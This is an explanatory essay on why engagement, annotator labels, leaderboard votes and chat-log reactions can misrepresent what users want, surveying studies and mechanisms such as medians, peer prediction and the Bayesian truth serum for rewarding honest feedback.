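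Some people try to steer recommendations. *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021) reports interviews in which users described clicking, searching and editing playlists to send a message to the system. One user would "actively pick something that is the direct opposite" of an unwanted recommendation, so that the system would conclude they liked MSNBC and not Fox News. Such a click is performative, but it could still reflect what the person wants quite accurately.

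The company could also help by varying what it shows users. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model a platform that first shows each user a mix of popular and niche items, then learns from what the user picks. In their model, a sufficiently patient platform can come close to the best possible engagement and user benefit without measuring the benefit. This works when users' choices reveal their tastes once they have seen the alternatives, so it helps less with content that people choose and later regret.

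### What Twitter users said they wanted

Field evidence on these models comes mostly from social media. Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting whether users would, for example, reply, retweet or linger for at least two minutes. The researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user and the ten latest from accounts that user followed. Participants then saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

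Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site than a chronological feed did. But the participants rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations better than the chronological feed's, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations worse.

The algorithm also selected posts that expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more animosity toward the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24), and that left readers feeling worse about their opponents (by 0.17). The comparison feed showed only posts from accounts that participants had chosen to follow, so their choice of accounts can't explain the difference.

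These results fit the idea that engagement partly reflects impulse, but they don't prove it. A person can linger over an infuriating tweet because she is working out a reply she considers important. That would be deliberate, even if she said in a survey that she would prefer fewer such tweets. The algorithm also didn't lower stated satisfaction with tweets in general, so the audit doesn't support the claim that people generally dislike what engagement ranking gives them.

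Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by stated preference. They selected the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly 20 that person had rated. This feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side. It contained less hostility toward the reader's own group and about as much toward the other group as the algorithm's feed did. Ranking by stated preference therefore risked shutting out opponents' views more than engagement ranking did.

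That part of the study was exploratory, and the engagement algorithm had already selected about half of the available tweets. With more to choose from, people might have picked civil tweets from the other side. Many tweets also had the same score, so the researchers could fix much of the problem by breaking ties in favor of tweets without hostility toward opponents. Still, the result is a problem for the view that people's considered preferences are always better to follow. Some participants may have sincerely wanted to read attacks on their opponents and would still have wanted to a month later. Their endorsement would be genuine, but a company couldn't learn from it how those tweets affect anyone else.

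### Is coming back better evidence?

One reply is that companies should measure whether people return. A person may stay too long because each item leads to the next, but if she comes back three weeks later, she has had time to think about whether the earlier visit was worthwhile. This is why Meta's finding that hearts are associated with higher retention is interesting.

The model that Kleinberg and colleagues propose supports this reply, because in it the deliberate self decides whether to visit. Suppose the value of what users give up to view an item is spread evenly between 0.5 and 2, because they have different alternatives. In the earlier example, the more interesting content and the more moreish content both produced sessions of nine items. Everyone still visits for the interesting content, but only the 41% of users who give up less than about 1.1 per item still visit for the moreish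 content. The average for the moreish content over all users, including those who stay away, is then 3.7 items, compared with 5 for the original content. A company would therefore see the harm if it tracked visitors or total use, but not if it tracked only session length.

Return visits are an ambiguous sign of approval even in theory. Saig and Rosenfeld, in *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), model users who visit more often when the content is better, but whose interest declines with heavy use. A drop in visits could then mean that a user has overused content they like. A chatbot that solves a problem completely may also get fewer visits than one that leaves the user with more to ask.

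Habit is a more serious difficulty. Kleinberg and colleagues leave it out of their model, but acknowledge that it may play a large part in overuse. If someone opens an app automatically whenever she is bored, her impulsive self decides whether she visits as well as how long she stays. They also point out that people often come across a platform's content without choosing to visit it, as when a friend shares a video elsewhere. People can come across a chatbot in the same way if a phone maker has built it into the search bar.

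Habit matters more because people's use of a product doesn't always match how much they like it. Psychologists distinguish *liking*, the pleasure people get from an experience, from *wanting*, the drive to seek it out again. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more while liking it less.

### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this separation in a randomized trial with 2,028 British adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Participants talked to a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make it more or less *relationship-seeking*. The most relationship-seeking version joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed interest in the user,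 while the least was formal and distant.

At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. About half of that change came from people tiring of the warm versions, and the rest from others growing fonder of the cold ones. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed between the two at any stage. Developers who train on first impressions would therefore be relying on approval that fails the reflective test, and would overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot a month later.

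Meanwhile, participants grew more attached. Each week they reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended. This sadness averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions and rose faster over the month. People who had used the warm versions were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. Yet four weeks of use did not discernibly benefit their psychological or social health.

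Growing attachment isn't bad in itself, since attachment also deepens in good friendships as the novelty wears off. Kirk and colleagues reply that people in good friendships also come to feel better understood, whereas their participants felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, especially by the warm versions. A stronger objection is that most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so some of it may have been a reaction to the study ending.

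The topic of conversation produced a similar pattern. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to discuss personal and emotional matters and others to discuss British politics. Averaged over the month, the emotional conversations scored 4 points lower for helpfulness, and their scores fell faster. But people in that group relied on the chatbot more, and the gap in reliance grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. People have less reason to rely on a chatbot after a debate about policy, so the growth of the gap is stronger evidence than its size. A developer who measured only reliance would have thought these conversations were getting better.

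The trial is good evidence that wanting and liking can separate, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. The researchers scheduled the conversations, so participants did not freely choose to return each day. The changes were also modest, and four weeks may be too short for either benefits or serious dependence to appear.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and could continue for longer if they wished. People who spent more time with it tended to be lonelier, socialize less, depend on it more emotionally and use it more compulsively, according to the summary in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), though the associations were small.

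Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the long conversations instead of the reverse. Either way, the result is evidence against using minutes as a measure of benefit. If lonely people talk longest, a developer who rewards long conversations will give their habits the most weight.

Other evidence is more favorable. In a week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants felt less lonely after each daily session with a companion chatbot than before it, and on most days less lonely than a control group. Loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, so the gradual decline is weak evidence of the chatbot's effect. The relief after each session is better evidence, and it is compatible with the findings of Kirk and colleagues, because a chatbot can make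 people feel better every evening and still leave them no better off at the end of the month. People would then have a sensible reason to return each evening, but their return would be poor evidence of lasting benefit.

### Separating habit from value

A developer can learn more from engagement by adding a small amount of other data. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they want to spend and comparing their answers with how much they do spend. In their model, the difference is the number of extra items, which depends only on moreishness. A developer shouldn't try to reduce this difference to zero, because it is also zero for people who never visit, but can use it to decide how far to trust session length.

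Another way to check whether people want to keep using an app is to suggest a break. Someone who is still interested will carry on, while someone who was continuing on impulse has a chance to leave. A chatbot could suggest breaks at random points in long conversations. If people often left when it did, much of the time they had been spending was probably unwanted.

For return visits, the equivalent is a longer break. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave up social media for a while and did not seem less happy, and some seemed happier. A chatbot company could ask a random group of willing users to stop for a month, then compare their wellbeing and work with those of users who carried on. It shouldn't only ask whether they missed the chatbot, because missing it could be a sign of either value or dependence. Kirk and colleagues found that people can become sadder about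 losing a chatbot without having benefited from it.

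## Raters and voters who shirk or misreport, and schemes that reward honesty

Unlike people who use a chatbot out of habit, some people who supply feedback have something to gain by misleading its developer. A paid annotator can collect the same fee for less work by clicking at random or copying an AI's answer. A participant who wants a model to share her politics can exaggerate her preferences. A company's supporters can vote for its model on a public leaderboard regardless of what they think of its answers. Economists have designed rules and payments meant to reward honesty in such cases, and researchers have begun to adapt them to AI feedback.

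### Annotators who save effort

Random clicks weaken a reward model's preferences without reversing them, but real careless answers may not be random. In the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many responses in the data aren't preferences at all, because people answer questions on which they have no opinion or invent one on the spot. In two datasets, annotators' inconsistency leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

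This doesn't show that the remaining annotators were right or that the others were lazy, since a conscientious person can answer a hard question inconsistently. But a developer can't assume that half-formed answers will cancel out.

Annotators who let a chatbot answer for them are harder to catch, because their answers look consistent and plausible. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that up to 40% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, used language models to cheat when summarizing text. That estimate is a poor guide to preference data today. People have less reason to use AI to choose between two answers than to write a summary, but the models have improved a great deal since 2023, and a choice leaves no text for a detector to examine.

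Labels copied from an AI aren't always worse than an annotator's own. Zhang and colleagues also cite studies in which language models labeled text more accurately or consistently than people did. But a developer who wanted an AI's opinion could get it directly, without paying annotators. If annotators secretly copy an AI, the reward model learns that AI's preferences while the developer believes it is learning people's.

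### Exaggerating to move the result

Other participants put in effort but want to influence the outcome. Suppose five people help decide how long a chatbot's answers should be, and their ideal lengths are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 sentences. If the developer uses the mean, the answer is 5. The person who wants 8 can claim to want 18, which raises the mean to 7. If she knew the others' answers, she could claim 23 and get exactly 8.

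The median is also 5, and it stays there whether she reports 8, 18 or 1,000. She can move it only by reporting less than 5, which takes it further from what she wants. Nobody else can gain by misreporting either, as long as each person prefers a length closer to her ideal. Economists call a rule *strategyproof* if no participant can ever do better by lying.

The median achieves this because it doesn't depend on how far people are from the middle. If the last person really did need 18 sentences, the median would be the same as if she were exaggerating.

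Annotators can exaggerate even when they only compare answers and never state a number. A standard reward model in effect ranks answers by *Borda count*, in which each person gives an answer one point for every alternative she ranks below it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with showing that ranking answers this way can give annotators a reason to misreport.

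For example, suppose three annotators rank three answers B, A, C, and two rank them A, B, C. Honest reports give B 8 points, A 7 and C none. If the two who favor A falsely rank C above B, then B drops to 6 points and A wins, although most annotators prefer B to A and all of them think C is the worst answer.

The textbook chapter *Aggregation* derives a similar link between Direct Preference Optimization and the Borda count. Direct Preference Optimization trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The link may not hold if developers show annotators some kinds of answer more often than others, or if the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't fit the annotators' choices. If the link fails, the voting rule changes, but that doesn't make it strategyproof.

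### What one participant in *k* can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies participants who care about the model's final behavior. Each participant's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. In a concrete version of one of the paper's examples, one participant cares only about brevity and another only about sources. Answer A scores 0.5 for each feature, and answer B scores 0.75 for brevity and zero for sources.

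If both participants are honest, A is worth 1 in total and B is worth 0.75, so the developer trains the model to give answers like A, and the first participant gets 0.5. But if she pretends to dislike sources as much as she likes brevity, A appears to be worth nothing to her and its total falls to 0.5. The developer then trains the model to give answers like B, so she gets 0.75 and the other participant gets nothing.

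One strategic participant can do far more damage when the model has features that nobody else cares about. Suppose nine participants out of ten want accurate answers, worth 1 to each of them, and the tenth wants inaccurate ones just as much. Accuracy has a net value of 8. If the inaccurate answer uses bullet points and the accurate one doesn't, the tenth participant can claim that bullet points are worth 9 to her. The inaccurate answer then wins, because no one else has a view on bullet points that would offset her claim.

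When she compares answers, she makes this claim by always choosing the bulleted one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, choosing it 99 times in 100 implies a gap of 4.6 between the scores, and choosing it every time implies an infinite gap.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a participant who misreports her preferences can make the result almost arbitrarily bad under a method that combines participants' separate reward functions. If a developer pools all the comparisons in one reward model, a single person's influence should be closer to her share of the data, though an organized group could still supply a large share.

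A strategyproof method would remove the incentive to lie, but it can lead to very poor outcomes. Kleine Buening and colleagues rely on a classic voting theorem, which implies that if there are no limits on what people may want, any such method must either follow one fixed participant or always choose between the same two outcomes, both of which might be worthless to everyone.

A method that follows one participant can be nearly as bad. Suppose X is worth 1 to her and nothing to the other nine, while Y is worth 0.99 to her and 1 to each of the others. The method chooses X, with a total value of 1, over Y, with a total of 9.99. With *k* participants, any strategyproof method can do *k* times worse than the best policy.

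This is a worst case. If participants mostly agree, following one of them does little harm, and a method that people could manipulate may still work well if few of them try. The theorem also assumes that the developer can't pay people for honesty.

The *pessimistic median*, which Kleine Buening and colleagues propose as a compromise, works in four steps.

1. From each participant's comparisons, estimate how much weight she gives to each feature.
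2. Put a margin of error around each estimate, since her choices are limited and noisy.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across participants, and repeat this for every combination of weights within the margins.
4. Find the lowest value that each possible policy could have under these medians, and choose the policy whose lowest value is highest.

In the bullet-point example, nine of the ten participants give bullet points no weight, so the median weight is zero whatever the tenth claims. The median weight on accuracy is positive, so the method chooses accurate answers.

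The compromise works because it is limited to situations where the model can adjust every feature independently of the others, for example by adding bullet points without losing accuracy. This condition fails if being more helpful sometimes means taking more risks.

Even then the method is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors can create small gains from lying. The bound on those gains halves when each participant makes four times as many comparisons. Each participant's comparisons also have to be varied enough to reveal their preferences about any policy that a lie might produce, not just the best one.

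More participants bring the median closer to the average the developer wants, but they also increase the estimation error term in the proof's bound. If the number of participants rose from 100 to 400, each person would have to make sixteen times as many comparisons to keep that term constant.

### Paying for effort as well as honesty

Using a median doesn't solve the problem of an annotator who clicks at random to save time. Economists treat her as the *agent* in a principal-agent problem, in which the *principal*, here the developer, pays for work whose quality it can't directly observe. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models an annotator who weighs the value of her payment against the burden of the work. The developer sets the payment rule, knowing that she will then choose how much effort to make. It checks her work with *golden questions*, which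 are comparisons with known answers.

Suppose careful annotators answer 90% of comparisons correctly and those who click at random answer 50% correctly. Suppose also that careful reading takes extra effort worth 20 cents per comparison. If a tenth of the comparisons are golden, careful reading adds only 0.04 correct golden answers per comparison, so the developer must pay more than $5 for each correct golden answer to make careful reading worthwhile. Large bonuses on a few questions make an annotator's income depend heavily on luck, and cautious people may want extra pay to accept that.

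Effort and honesty are separate choices. An annotator can read both answers carefully and then report the preference she thinks the developer wants to hear. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan include both choices in one principal-agent model and name three properties that a good payment scheme should have.

As the names suggest, *Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility* is meant to prevent annotators from settling into answers that ignore what they were asked to compare. *ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility* builds on the standard requirement that honesty be each person's best strategy when everyone else is honest. *Effort Competitiveness* concerns whether the scheme rewards effort. Manyika and colleagues propose a scheme, Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" can satisfy all three properties, so for now the properties are design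 goals.

Such payments don't suit ordinary chatbot users, who have no contract and won't take a test. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes filtering and weighting users' choices using known differences in quality between models. A user who regularly prefers the better model's answers would count for more. But this could discount someone who sincerely likes the weaker model for a reason the developer overlooked.

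### Scoring annotators against one another

Golden questions need correct answers, and many questions about preferences don't have one. *Peer prediction* replaces the known answer with other people's reports. The simplest version would pay two annotators whenever they agree, but both could then collect every payment by always choosing the first answer shown.

In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed rewarding annotators for how often they agree on the same question, minus how often they agree on different questions. Two careful annotators who are each right 90% of the time will agree on the same question 82% of the time and on different questions about half the time, so they score about 0.32. If both always choose the first answer, they agree 100% of the time whether or not the questions match, so they score zero.

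Comparisons complicate this because the questions are related. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, turn this into a payment rule. If an annotator has compared A with B, the scheme finds a third answer, C, that one peer has compared with B and another has compared with A. Writing each report as 1 if the person preferred the first answer named and −1 otherwise, her payment is

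$$s_{AB} \times s_{CB} - s_{AB} \times s_{CA}$$

A rater who thinks A is better than B should expect C to beat B more often than it beats A. If all six possible true orders of the three answers are equally likely, and each person judges a pair correctly 90% of the time, an honest report earns 0.43 on average and a reversed one loses the same amount.

Chen and colleagues tried the rule on the sushi preferences of 249 people. More than 75% would have earned a positive payment with their real answers, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. The respondents were not answering to earn these payments, so the test shows that the scheme would reward honesty but not that it would make people more honest. The main analysis used a deliberately similar group of people, though the results held in further tests on more varied groups. Chen and colleagues warn that the scheme may fail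 when preferences are polarized, because an annotator whose payment depends on two people with opposite tastes might do better by lying.

Collusion is a more general weakness. If annotators always chose the longer answer, and it was shown first half the time, they would agree on every comparison but on only half of the mismatched pairs. They would score 0.5 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, more than the 0.32 for careful work. They wouldn't have to talk to each other, since length is an obvious cue.

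Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) note in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that honesty is typically not the equilibrium that pays participants the most in the original form of peer prediction. In an experiment reported in *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014), participants learned to coordinate on uninformative answers under peer prediction, but most players were consistently honest without it. Peer prediction can therefore damage data from people who had little reason to lie.

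Paying annotators for agreement can reward shared mistakes even without collusion. If most annotators fall for a fluent wrong answer, one who has checked the facts may expect her peers to disagree with her, and she then earns more by giving their answer than her own. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) shows that honesty can be the best strategy when annotators are paid for agreeing on rankings, but only if each annotator's honest comparison is more likely than not to match a peer's, whatever else she knows. That condition fails for an annotator who has reason to expect her peers to disagree.

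A milder version of the problem affects people with weak opinions. *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies raters who must turn a finely graded impression into one of two reports. If most answers are good and the scheme rewards raters for agreeing, a rater who finds an answer slightly disappointing may still approve of it because she expects her peer to.

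### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Paying for agreement gives people with unusual opinions a reason to hide them. Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, avoids this by asking each person for her own answer and for an estimate of how many people will give each answer. Every answer then gets a score:

$$\text{score} = \ln\left(\frac{\text{actual share}}{\text{average predicted share}}\right)$$

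The average prediction is a geometric mean, and people also earn points for accurate predictions. Suppose 30% of people choose A when the average prediction was 20%. A scores ln(1.5), or 0.41. The other 70% choose B when the average prediction was 80%, so B scores ln(0.875), or −0.13. A gets the higher score, even though fewer people chose it, because it was more common than people predicted.

People can expect honest answers to score well if they treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who likes blunt answers will tend to think this taste is more common than others think it is. She therefore expects the average prediction to be too low, so she should expect the reply "I like blunt answers" to score well. Someone who dislikes them can reason the same way about her own reply.

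Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognized, including 24 that the researchers had made up. Some participants learned that a score rewarding honesty would decide which third of them received $25, while a control group learned that the choice would be random. Within each group, some people also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognize.

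In the control group, the 10 cents led people to claim more of the made-up items. People under the truth serum claimed fewer of them than ordinary controls, even when they were also earning the 10 cents, and recognized about as many real items. The researchers had told them that an MIT professor invented the method and that it had appeared in *Science*, so the explanation itself may have helped. But in another experiment, when the researchers made the payments without explaining them, people claimed fewer made-up items as the survey went on. *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) also found that the method improved honesty in large online surveys where the researchers knew roughly how honest answers should be distributed.

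In small groups, the truth serum can reward lying over honesty. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example in which a person has had a good experience and believes that anyone else has a 76% chance of having had one too. In a very large group, her expected score is 0.19 for reporting her experience honestly and −0.24 for lying. In a group of three, it is −0.45 for honesty and 0.30 for lying. The measured share in the group of three can only be one-third or two-thirds, so a common answer often looks less common than predicted.

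Witkowski and Parkes's alternative works with three or more people. It adjusts a second person's prediction up or down depending on the first person's answer, then scores the adjusted prediction against a third person's answer. In the same example, this part of the payment averages 0.79 for an honest report and 0.66 for a lie. The method handles only questions with two possible answers, which would be enough for thumbs ratings and for comparisons without ties. This limit matters less than the original method's minimum group size, because AI feedback data often has only a few annotators per comparison.

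These schemes also assume that everyone starts with the same beliefs about which answers are likely. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to train and evaluate language models, calls this assumption the biggest barrier to practical use. It proves that a sufficiently large and diverse pool of participants can make up for differences in their starting beliefs. But diversity doesn't help if no participant has noticed a mistake.

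### When annotators copy the same model

Annotators can coordinate even better by using a language model than by choosing based on length. Two people who paste the same comparison into the same chatbot will usually get the same choice, even if they don't know about each other.

Zhang and colleagues adapt peer prediction to annotators who may copy their labels from a language model. The developer first has a language model label the comparisons. It then applies Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which checks whether annotators agree more on the same comparison than on different ones, but only among comparisons that the model labeled the same way. Agreement that comes entirely from copying the model then mostly cancels out, and the remaining agreement reflects information that the annotators share and the model lacks.

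The researchers tested this on 10,461 comparisons of AI answers, each labeled by two ordinary annotators and two experts. Since nobody knew which real annotators had cheated, they replaced some of them with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% mostly gave the most common label.

The new score ranked an original annotator above a simulated cheater 85% of the time on average, compared with 70% for the best older methods. For the least favorable mixtures of cheaters, the older methods were right less than 50% of the time, while the new score was right 77% of the time.

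An error rate of 15% is too high for a developer to dock people's pay based on the score alone. The score is also unfair to an honest annotator whose taste matches the model's, because her labels add nothing to what the developer already has. It is more useful for estimating how much human information a dataset contains, or for choosing whose work to check by hand.

The method works best when the developer uses the same model as the cheaters. With a different model, some of the copied agreement remains. The method also assumes a lazy cheater, who either does the work or copies, so it may miss someone who reads the answers and then blends her own opinion with the model's. The most important limitation is that the test used only GPT-4 and older or smaller models. Before the researchers corrected for the output of their own copy of GPT-4, GPT-4's labels were already more informative about a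 human's label than one expert's labels were about another's. As models get better at predicting people's choices, the score will have less human information to detect.

### Rigged votes on leaderboards

Payments for honesty are of little use on a public leaderboard, where voters are anonymous and the gain from a false vote comes from outside the platform. Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, shows visitors answers from two unnamed models and reveals the names only after they vote. Researchers showed in 2025 that people could often identify a model before voting by recognizing its style or asking questions that drew distinctive replies. In simulations, a fairly small number of targeted votes could move a model up several places.

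If a model has won half of 3,000 votes against equally strong rivals, another 200 wins would raise its score by about 22 points on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. That could easily change the order near the top, where scores are close together.

A company can also raise its ranking without any false votes by testing many versions of a model in private and publishing only the best result. If ten versions are equally good and chance moves their scores by about 10 points either way, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. Other researchers reported in 2025 that a few large companies had tested many versions this way, and argued that it gave them an unfair advantage. Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis and defended private testing as a service that helps developers learn what people prefer. They also tightened their rules after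 a developer entered a version tuned for conversation that differed from its public release.

Fresh votes after release would remove the luck from a published score, but not the advantage of having chosen, from many versions, the one whose style voters like best. Every vote for that version may be sincere, so the operators can't find the problem by looking for dishonest voters.

The site has tried to prevent rigging with tests to block bots, limits on voting, statistical checks for unusual voters, and a rule that discards votes if a model reveals its name. The statistical checks work best against crude attacks. A person who usually votes normally and cheats only when her chosen model appears will look much like an honest fan.

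She has to wait for her model to appear. If the site picks two models at random from 100, hers will appear once in every 50 votes, so casting 200 false votes would take about 10,000 votes. At a minute each, that is 167 hours. An ordinary visitor would never do that much, but at $20 an hour it comes to about $3,300, which is very little for a company whose sales depend on its ranking. Blocking bots makes rigging more expensive, but at that price rigging can still be profitable.

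## Telling informative reactions from polite or uninformed ones in chat logs

Developers can test and pay the annotators they hire, but not the much larger number of people who use a chatbot. Those users still react to answers in their next messages. Developers keep the logs, so they can pick out the few reactions that show whether an answer was good, without asking users for new ones.

Suppose a chatbot succeeds at 20% of its tasks, and users thank it after 90% of the successes and 40% of the failures. Out of 100 attempts, they will thank it for 18 successes and 32 failures, so only 36% of the thanked attempts succeeded. Training the chatbot on those attempts would mostly teach it to repeat failures.

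The result depends on both politeness and the success rate. If the chatbot succeeded 80% of the time, equally polite users would give 90% of their thanks for successes. Polite thanks are therefore most misleading when the model is weak or the task is hard. Missing thanks can be more informative than thanks, since only 2 of the 50 unthanked attempts in the first case succeeded.

The developer can make approval a better sign of success by filtering out thanks that are only for the effort. If the filter removed enough of them that only 5% of failures still counted as approved, 82% of the approved attempts would be successes. The filter shouldn't remove all thanks, though. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) classes short thank-yous to ChatGPT as social gestures, but notes that they often come at the end of a successful exchange.

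### Complaints and praise in real conversations

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a free service running OpenAI's GPT models. The model classed 82% of the messages as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. Most of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

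Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found far more feedback. They labeled 109 conversations by hand from WildChat and LMSYS (a collection from the leaderboard site now called Arena). In longer conversations, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. But they counted a message as negative if the user pointed out a mistake, rephrased a request or asked for something missing, so "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" would count. The amount of feedback found in a log depends heavily on whether researchers treat such a message as a complaint or just the next step.

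Extracting the feedback automatically was difficult. Two people labeling the same conversations agreed well, but GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages they marked as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback. Newer models can probably do better.

Training on some of this praise would reward harmful responses. In both collections, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and when Liu and colleagues read them, they found users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused. Some LMSYS users' praise was performative, meant to encourage the model to produce more harmful material.

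Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 20,000 answers that users had complained about, with or without using the complaint, and trained smaller models on the results. They tested these models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex ones. The scores below are for Vicuna-7B trained on WildChat.

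| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Random answers, rewritten from scratch | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| Answers with complaints, rewritten from scratch | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Answers with complaints, rewritten using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaint gave the best result on MT-Bench and the worst on WildBench. Across two models and two sources of conversations, it beat rewriting from scratch in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench and lost all four on WildBench.

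Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations, which they did not test. Training on past failures may help only with easier tasks. Alternatively, since WildBench requests are already clear, a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely.

Another of their results fits the second explanation. They used a reward model to compare the two kinds of rewritten answer for LMSYS. The answer that used the complaint won 19% of the time when the model was given only the original request, and 48% when it was also given the complaint. Many complaints apparently asked for something the original request hadn't mentioned, so they were better evidence of what that user wanted next than of a fault in the first answer.

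Complaints can still train a useful reward model. Peng and colleagues trained one on 186,000 reactions from WildChat and compared it with eight conventional reward models. It scored 69.7% on a difficult test of choosing correct answers despite misleading differences in style, while the best conventional model scored 62.8%. They think it did better because users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. It did worse than most of the others on an older general benchmark, where it scored 86% and the best model scored 95%.

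### Learning from users every night

In *Learning through Discernment*, Sirisilp Kongsilp tested what happens when a model keeps learning from reactions. A small language model did 30 tasks a day, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. Every night the model trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Kongsilp ran 127 simulated deployments, each lasting from 6 days to a year.

Most runs used a simulated online shop, where the model had to find and buy a product that matched a request. The model initially scored about 13 out of 100. The first experiment compared several judges over 14 days, with users who reacted plainly to what the model bought.

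| Who decided which attempts to learn from | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The shop's record of the true outcome | 63 |
| A fixed rule applied to the user's verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | 27 |
| The model itself, shown the user's words | 23 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14 |

The models that judged themselves did well at first, averaging 55 after a week without the user's words and 45 with them. They then lost most of their gains. Five more models that judged themselves with the user's words averaged 5 after a year. A model that learned from the true outcome scored 61 after a year.

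Kongsilp then trained a separate model to score attempts based on users' reactions. Its input included the request and what the user did and said next, but not the attempt itself. Kongsilp kept this model fixed throughout each run so that the model being trained couldn't change how its attempts were scored.

The first version was trained mostly on the satisfaction labels that Peng and colleagues had attached to WildChat messages. With plain-spoken users, it led to an average score of 40 after 14 days. But in a separate check, it classified warm thanks as full approval even though the attempt had failed.

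For the second version, a larger model labeled about 111,000 reactions and wrote several thousand harder ones, such as sarcasm and polite disappointment. Kongsilp also made the simulated users more realistic, so that they sometimes gave up politely or moved on without comment. Three of the five runs fell to scores of 0 to 3 after the first night and never recovered. In each, the reader had counted one to three polite give-ups as successes. One shopper asked for a pair of loafers, and the model bought nothing. She thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the reader gave the attempt the top score with 92% confidence.

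The low base rate helps explain why a few mistakes did so much damage. Before training, the model bought something on only 19% of its test tasks, so users had many failures to respond to politely. Training the model on failures that users thanked it for then makes success even rarer. In the earlier example, if the success rate fell from 20% to 5%, the share of thanked attempts that had succeeded would fall from 36% to 11%.

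The third version first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and scored it only if it was. On reactions recorded in the previous experiment, it misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version, but it recognized only 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%. Four of its five runs scored 53 to 60 by day 14, close to the 63 achieved with the true outcome. The fifth fell to 0 after learning from a single polite give-up.

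The four successful runs then declined, scoring between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most 10% of the attempts they had learned from were failures. They had accepted only about two attempts a day, a tenth as many as the runs that used the true outcome. Too little training data could explain the decline, although runs with even less had kept their gains for 14 days in an earlier experiment. Kongsilp suggests testing this by limiting a run that uses the true outcome to two accepted attempts a day.

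### Sincere thanks for failed work

A better reader can't help when users don't know whether the work succeeded. Kongsilp also tested the third version on customer-service tasks, where another language model played the customer and the agent had to change things like flight bookings in a database the customer couldn't see. The reader accepted 444 conversations during these runs, but only 89 (20%) had succeeded. In the rest, the customer had thanked the agent even though it had failed.

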